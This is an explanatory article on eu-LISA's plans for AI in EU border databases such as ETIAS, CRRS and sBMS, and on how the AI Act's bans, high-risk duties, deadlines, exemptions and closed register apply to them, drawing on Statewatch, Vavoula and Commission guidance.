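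eu-LISA put a disclaimer on the cover saying that the study reflects neither its position nor any future decision, and the consultants called for detailed design work before any deployment. There is no public evidence that the agency has built any of the seven uses. CRRS itself wasn't in operation at the end of 2025. In undated slides, eu-LISA lists CRRS among its "usages" of AI, with the aim of finding undetected trends, but the slides mix working systems with plans.

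### Fixed rules and models that learn

The screening rules in Article 33 are fixed. The indicator for Auckland flags the same combination of traits until someone at Frontex changes it. An officer or a judge can read the indicator and see why it flagged the waiter.

If some 27-year-olds have overstayed, a self-learning model might extend the age range to include them and give more weight to the job group, without anyone's approval. It might identify more overstayers, but nobody would have decided that 27-year-olds are risky, and if the model is complex, it could be impossible to explain why it flagged one person and not another.

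The EU Court of Justice dealt with this problem in June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), an earlier case brought by the same Belgian group. It concerned a directive under which police screen airline passenger data against "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that, because such systems are opaque, it could be impossible to explain a match. Human review would then lose its purpose, and passengers could lose their right to an effective remedy in court.

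The Court's objection was narrower than Statewatch's reading, which is that the judgment bars any use of AI to identify risk criteria. The judgment doesn't clearly prohibit a model from suggesting a pattern to Frontex staff, who then examine the evidence and write a fixed indicator themselves. It also doesn't automatically apply to ETIAS, since Article 33 doesn't use the word "pre-determined". But the argument about opacity and remedies rests on fundamental rights that ETIAS applicants also have. Article 33 itself supports a similar limit for ETIAS, because it makes Frontex responsible for defining, testing and revising each indicator, which Frontex couldn't properly do if a model rewrote the indicators by itself.

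The seven proposed uses therefore carry different legal risks. A tool that warns staff about an outdated indicator could make the system fairer, but a model that labels individual applications suspicious would be much harder to defend, particularly if officers couldn't see why an application was flagged. Statewatch suggests that, under the study's proposals, AI tools alone could label someone a risk. But the consultants described tools that assist officers, and the ETIAS law still requires a person to decide any refusal.

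### A series of AI plans

eu-LISA's wider interest in AI began with internal efficiency as well as travellers. In July 2020 it published *Artificial Intelligence in the Operational Management of Large-scale IT Systems*, a report on how AI could help the agency and the authorities it serves. ETIAS was one of the areas it identified.

The agency set up a working group on AI in February 2021. It asked national authorities what they wanted, and 20 countries replied. Statewatch found in the group's minutes that their top choice for AI in eu-LISA's systems was "passenger profiling". They considered fully automated decisions less feasible. The group had a three-year mandate but met only six times over 15 months.

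The October 2021 roadmap combined ten initiatives, including the plans for CRRS and for AI in the biometric matching engine. The most developed of the others was a chatbot for visa applicants. Consulates spend a lot of time answering questions about procedures and documents, which a chatbot could answer at any hour in the applicant's own language. Five countries had joined the project by February 2022, and the aim was to start the service in 2023. A law of November 2023 included a chatbot in the EU's future online visa platform, but the Commission still had to adopt detailed rules before the platform could open. The chatbot is far less dangerous than risk profiling, although a wrong answer could still lead to someone being refused a visa.

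Two pilots concerned the agency's own work. One would predict faults in its IT systems and suggest repairs, and the other would give the service desk a chatbot and a tool for sorting incoming problems. eu-LISA scheduled both for 2025 to 2027, but put question marks after the dates. It also wanted a laboratory to test its own AI and, later, products that national authorities build or buy. The lab was due by the end of 2025, after a €400,000 feasibility study. In March 2026 the agency was still proposing a shared platform for testing biometric software, one part of the lab's intended work.

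eu-LISA also worked on a report about AI in criminal justice with Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, and published a factsheet on the subject in July 2022. The roadmap had suggested that AI could help joint investigation teams translate documents, pick out names in large collections of text, and search audio and video for victims or suspects. But the only AI specifically mentioned in the 2023 law that set up a platform for these teams is machine translation, and only for administrative and financial material.

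In November 2024 eu-LISA held a roundtable in Budapest with officials and technology companies on AI in justice and home affairs. Such meetings help an agency with few specialists learn what is on the market. They also let companies promote their products to a major customer, which calls for caution because eu-LISA already depends heavily on contractors. In July 2026 eu-LISA published a report on AI coding tools, a more practical subject for the agency now that it writes more of its own software.

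### The centre of excellence

The most ambitious item in the roadmap was a Centre of Excellence for AI, which eu-LISA would host. The centre would coordinate AI strategy across European policing, borders, migration and justice, and help agencies and national authorities develop tools faster.

The idea for the centre came from a study that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Commission. After three workshops with eu-LISA and the Commission's home affairs department, Deloitte also designed the centre, under the contract for the visa chatbot, which was to be the centre's first project. eu-LISA scheduled the opening for late 2022 or early 2023, but the centre never opened.

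Statewatch, which obtained the design through a request for access to documents, objects that such a far-reaching plan went ahead without transparency or democratic scrutiny. The plan had an opening date but no step for approval by lawmakers, so it had gone beyond an idea that officials can reasonably explore in private before deciding whether to propose it. In the same roadmap, the agency left out building the platform for joint investigations because that would require a change to its founding law. It didn't apply the same caution to a body that would shape how police and border authorities across Europe use AI.

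When Statewatch asked about the centre, eu-LISA's press office gave no direct answer about its fate. It said the agency would take the necessary steps if member states and the Commission considered such a centre necessary. It did not mention the European Parliament.

The press office also said that the roadmap was only a draft that the management board hadn't formally adopted. The agency was instead preparing an AI strategy to organise the internal governance of its AI projects and ensure they comply with the AI Act. It expects to update the roadmap after adopting the strategy.

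## What the AI Act requires, and what its critics say

eu-LISA's planned strategy must comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act bans a short list of practices and permits other sensitive uses, which it calls high-risk, under strict conditions. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. Providers of most other software have light duties or none.

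The most detailed guide to which AI systems the Act treats as high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What the Act bans at the border

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain practices, including social scoring, in which software rates people on their behaviour over time and the rating leads to unjustified bad treatment. According to the European Commission, the ban could cover a system that ranked migrants by general trustworthiness.

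The Act also bans software that predicts from a person's profile or personality alone whether they will commit a crime. The ban covers only crimes, so software may still predict overstaying. Statewatch reports that Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of rights groups, tried and failed to extend the ban to migration. The European Data Protection Supervisor found the exclusion of administrative offences unconvincing in light of EU case law.

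A third ban stops police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time, with exceptions such as searches for missing people or terrorists. It has less effect at borders because the European Commission doesn't regard a border crossing point as a public place. In an airport, the ban applies in the common areas but not at passport control.

### The four high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and four of them concern migration, asylum and border control:

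- lie detectors and similar tools
- assessing the risk that a traveller or migrant poses to security or health, or of irregular migration
- helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when verifying travel documents

The AI Act's list of high-risk systems covers those used by EU agencies as well as national authorities, and the European Commission names eu-LISA as an example. A system stays on the list even if a person makes the final decision, because it is classified by its purpose.

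### Three border systems, sorted

An automated gate would compare the Canadian tourist's face with the photo on her passport's chip. The European Commission doesn't consider this kind of check, called verification, high-risk. According to the Act's preamble, it has only a minor effect on people's rights compared with systems that can identify large numbers of people without their participation. Niovi Vavoula, a legal scholar, objects in Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe’s Borders* (2024) that verification can discriminate too. This happens if the software wrongly rejects some groups more often than others, although an officer can usually correct the mistake.

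It is less clear whether the EES comparison on her second visit counts as verification, because the software checks her face against a file in a central database. The European Commission describes verification as a comparison with data on a device or document, or in a database that only the individual can unlock, and an EES file fits neither description. The comparison probably still counts, because it is one-to-one and serves only to confirm who she is, but the draft doesn't settle the point.

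An sBMS identification search is high-risk because it identifies a person for border control. It might also count as "remote biometric identification", a separate high-risk category for systems that identify people without their active involvement. Travellers at a booth knowingly present their faces and fingers, which suggests that the search isn't remote. But in one of the European Commission's examples, a gate that checks a traveller's face against a criminal database while verifying the passport does count as remote. If the search is remote too, it would need an assessment by an outside body, according to the Commission.

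The ETIAS screening rules might not count as AI under the Act, which covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. An indicator for young hospitality workers in Auckland just checks age, occupation and city of residence. However, the European Commission lists as high-risk an AI system that uses screening rules to flag applicants for travel permits. It also treats as high-risk a combined system in which AI finds patterns in past overstays and an ordinary rules engine applies them to named travellers, although neither part would be high-risk alone.

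If officials work out the risk patterns with ordinary statistics, the screening rules may stay outside the AI Act. If eu-LISA adds the machine learning that its consultants proposed for CRRS, and the results shape the indicators, the whole system becomes high-risk under the Act. The Act would require someone to test the system only in the second case, although a traveller could get the same flag in both.

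### The deadline for eu-LISA's databases

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

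Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards, guidance and the creation of national supervisory authorities were all behind schedule. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, had told a parliamentary committee in January that the change would give "a bit more time" to prepare them and provide legal certainty. More than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

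eu-LISA's databases have a separate deadline in Article 111(1), which the Omnibus left unchanged. It applies to AI systems that are components of the databases set up by the laws in Annex X. If they enter service before 2 August 2027, they must comply with the Act by 31 December 2030, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. The Article 5 bans apply regardless. Officials must also take the Act's requirements into account when they evaluate one of these databases, and lawmakers must do so when they amend or replace its law.

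The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex X* covers SIS, VIS, Eurodac, the EES, ETIAS, the index of criminal convictions and the interoperability components.

The Omnibus did change the next paragraph of Article 111, which covers other high-risk systems already in use. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly. Read together, the two paragraphs give a new high-risk component of an eu-LISA database one of three deadlines:

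| Component enters service | Deadline for the high-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| From 2 August to 1 December 2027 | Probably 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant redesign |
| From 2 December 2027 | Immediately |

The gap in the middle row looks accidental. In the original Act, the high-risk duties started a year before the August 2027 cut-off, so a component that entered service after the cut-off had to comply at once. The duties now start four months after the cut-off. A court could close the gap by deciding that the general rule for existing systems never covers components of these databases. A component that entered service in October 2027 would then have to comply that December.

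If eu-LISA put a machine-learning tool for ETIAS into service on 1 July 2027, the tool could run for three and a half years before it had to meet the high-risk duties. The same tool put into service in January 2028 would have to meet them from its first day. This gives the agency a reason to rush, although the technical problems with ETIAS may make that impossible.

sBMS, in service since May 2025, has until the end of 2030 to comply. Article 111(1) doesn't bring that deadline forward when a component's design changes. eu-LISA could arguably overhaul the matching software in 2028 and still have until the end of 2030, though a completely new engine would look more like a new system.

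### Is it a "total exemption"?

Statewatch calls Article 111(1) "a total exemption from the law until 2030", which goes too far because the Act's bans already apply. Statewatch also applies the cut-off date to when a database entered service, which would let eu-LISA add AI to VIS in 2029 and still wait until the end of 2030 to comply. The more natural reading is that the date applies to the AI component, since the Act uses the phrase "placed on the market or put into service" for AI systems.

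Other public authorities have until August 2030 to make their existing high-risk systems comply with the Act. eu-LISA's special treatment therefore amounts to five extra months and the freedom to redesign a system without bringing the deadline forward. The complaint is stronger against public authorities in general, which can run high-risk systems for years before they must meet the duties meant to control those risks.

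Vavoula finds the phasing understandable, because the EU is still building the links between the databases. She says the European Parliament pushed for the 2030 deadline. But she warns that CRRS, the statistics store, could become a "regulatory black site". Its data is anonymised, so she argues that neither data protection law nor the EDPS's oversight under that law covers it. If the AI Act doesn't apply to CRRS's tools either, nobody may supervise them until 2030.

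Data protection law applies again once someone uses a pattern from CRRS to flag a named traveller. The European Commission notes that statistics can still count as personal data if the groups are small or if someone could link them with other records. But bias may already be in the pattern by the time an officer sees the flag, so supervising only the last step isn't enough.

The gap may also outlast 2030. In the European Commission's view, an AI tool that produces only group statistics isn't high-risk by itself, so the deadline would change little for it. Vavoula makes a related complaint about migration-forecasting software, which the Parliament had wanted on the high-risk list. A government could use such forecasts to prepare shelters or to stop people before they arrive.

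### Who checks the provider?

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system isn't high-risk after all, even though it falls under a use in Annex III. The system must do no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
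- prepare for an assessment

Vavoula expects providers to treat most AI in this field as not high-risk, but that seems unlikely for the systems that matter most here. The exemption does not cover profiling, so it cannot apply to any AI that flags individual ETIAS applicants, and an identification search is more than a narrow procedural task. Providers that claim the exemption must also document their reasoning and register the system, and supervisors can overrule them and impose penalties. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

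Her prediction is more plausible for software that handles asylum interviews. The European Commission would exempt a tool that writes neutral summaries, but not one that assesses whether the applicant is credible. A summary that leaves out the applicant's explanation for a contradiction can damage the applicant's case even if the tool makes no assessment of credibility.

Vavoula also objects to Article 43(2), under which providers of high-risk border systems assess their own compliance. The main reply is that supervisors can still investigate and that remote identification faces a stricter procedure. But eu-LISA and the Commission favoured outside testing of biometric software in their March 2026 policy brief, and it would be odd for them to require less for software that determines whom to flag.

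### A second pair of eyes

Under Article 14, nobody may act on a biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The Act's preamble refers only to the "specificities" of these areas. Vavoula points out that the preamble doesn't explain what these are, although a wrong match can lead to detention, deportation or the refusal of asylum.

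A blanket waiver would be hard to justify on staffing grounds, even though a small border post may have only one officer at night and queues are already long. The rule requires a second check only for matches that someone wants to act on. In the invented example of 300,000 searches a day, the software reported about 330 matches, including false ones, or about one a day for every four or five of the 1,500 crossing points in the EES. A second officer could check most of these remotely. An exception for real emergencies would be easier to defend.

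### The closed register

The Act sets up an EU database of high-risk AI systems, and the public can search most of it. Article 49(4) puts systems for policing, migration, asylum and borders in a section that only the Commission and national authorities can see. According to Vavoula, providers can leave out some information altogether, including details of the training data, and authorities can omit the summary of their fundamental rights assessment.

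The police lobbied for secrecy about their AI systems. Statewatch obtained a document in which the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, took credit for "important changes in the Council position", including one on the mandatory publication of police AI systems.

There is a good argument for keeping the risk indicators secret. If travellers knew that ETIAS flagged hospitality workers from Auckland, a waiter from there could claim to be a student. But the argument doesn't justify hiding a system's name, purpose or error rates, since knowing how often a fingerprint search fails wouldn't help anyone evade it. The EU could publish these and keep the rest in the closed section.

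### Lie detectors

The Act bans emotion-reading AI in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but not at borders. An airport generally can't use it on its own staff, but border guards may be able to use it on passengers. Vavoula wants a complete ban. She argues that facial expressions don't reliably reveal what someone feels, that emotions differ between cultures, and that the software will reinforce racial suspicion of foreigners.

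In its draft, the European Commission classes AI lie detectors at borders as high-risk and denies them the Article 6(3) exemption. It acknowledges "documented risks of inaccuracy and bias" in these tools. The Commission also stresses that a high-risk label doesn't make a use lawful, since the authority must still comply with asylum law, data protection law and fundamental rights.

The accuracy requirement should in principle keep out a lie detector that doesn't work, but the detector's own provider may be the one who checks. Vavoula has the better argument, because authorities gain little from keeping the option to use a tool based on such weak science. The dispute has little direct bearing on eu-LISA, whose databases don't analyse emotions.

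### What protects travellers in the meantime

EU data protection law already applies to eu-LISA, Frontex and national authorities. National data protection authorities supervise border guards and police, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises EU agencies. The AI Act also makes the EDPS the supervisor of EU bodies' AI systems, a role that the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union confirmed in the Omnibus. Statewatch warns that data protection authorities lack the money and staff for their new work under the Act.

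The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also applies now, including the rights to privacy, equal treatment and an effective remedy in court. The Court of Justice relied on the Charter when it restricted self-learning systems in *Ligue des droits humains*, without needing the AI Act. The Charter is especially useful to people who apply from abroad, because the Act's individual rights don't extend to people outside the EU. The waiter in Auckland couldn't use the Act to demand an explanation of an AI system's role in his refusal, though Statewatch notes that he might still get one through data protection law or the Charter. The Act's duties on providers and authorities would still apply in his case.

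Each database's own law adds to the AI Act's protections, for example with a right of appeal. Travellers can ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected. Any AI that eu-LISA adds to a database must also comply with that database's limits on who may use the data and for what purpose.

These rights are more useful for correcting individual errors than for revealing a pattern of them. If the software confuses the Canadian tourist with an overstayer and she finds out, she can ask for a correction. But she can't easily learn how many other travellers it has confused, or whether it makes more mistakes with people of her age or skin colour. The high-risk duties would require eu-LISA to document the system's accuracy and look for bias. Unless the agency chooses to publish the results, though, she may be unable to see them even after 2030, because the register is closed.
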